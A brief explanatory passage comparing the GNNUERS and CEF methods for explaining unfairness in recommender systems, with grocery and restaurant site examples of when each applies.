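A grocery site could use GNNUERS to find out why its older customers get better recommendations, provided it knows their ages. CEF wouldn't help because it doesn't compare customers. A restaurant site that wants to give small businesses more exposure could use CEF without knowing its users' age or gender, but only if its recommender takes descriptive features as inputs. CEF works by changing those features, so it can't be used on a recommender that learns only from past visits.
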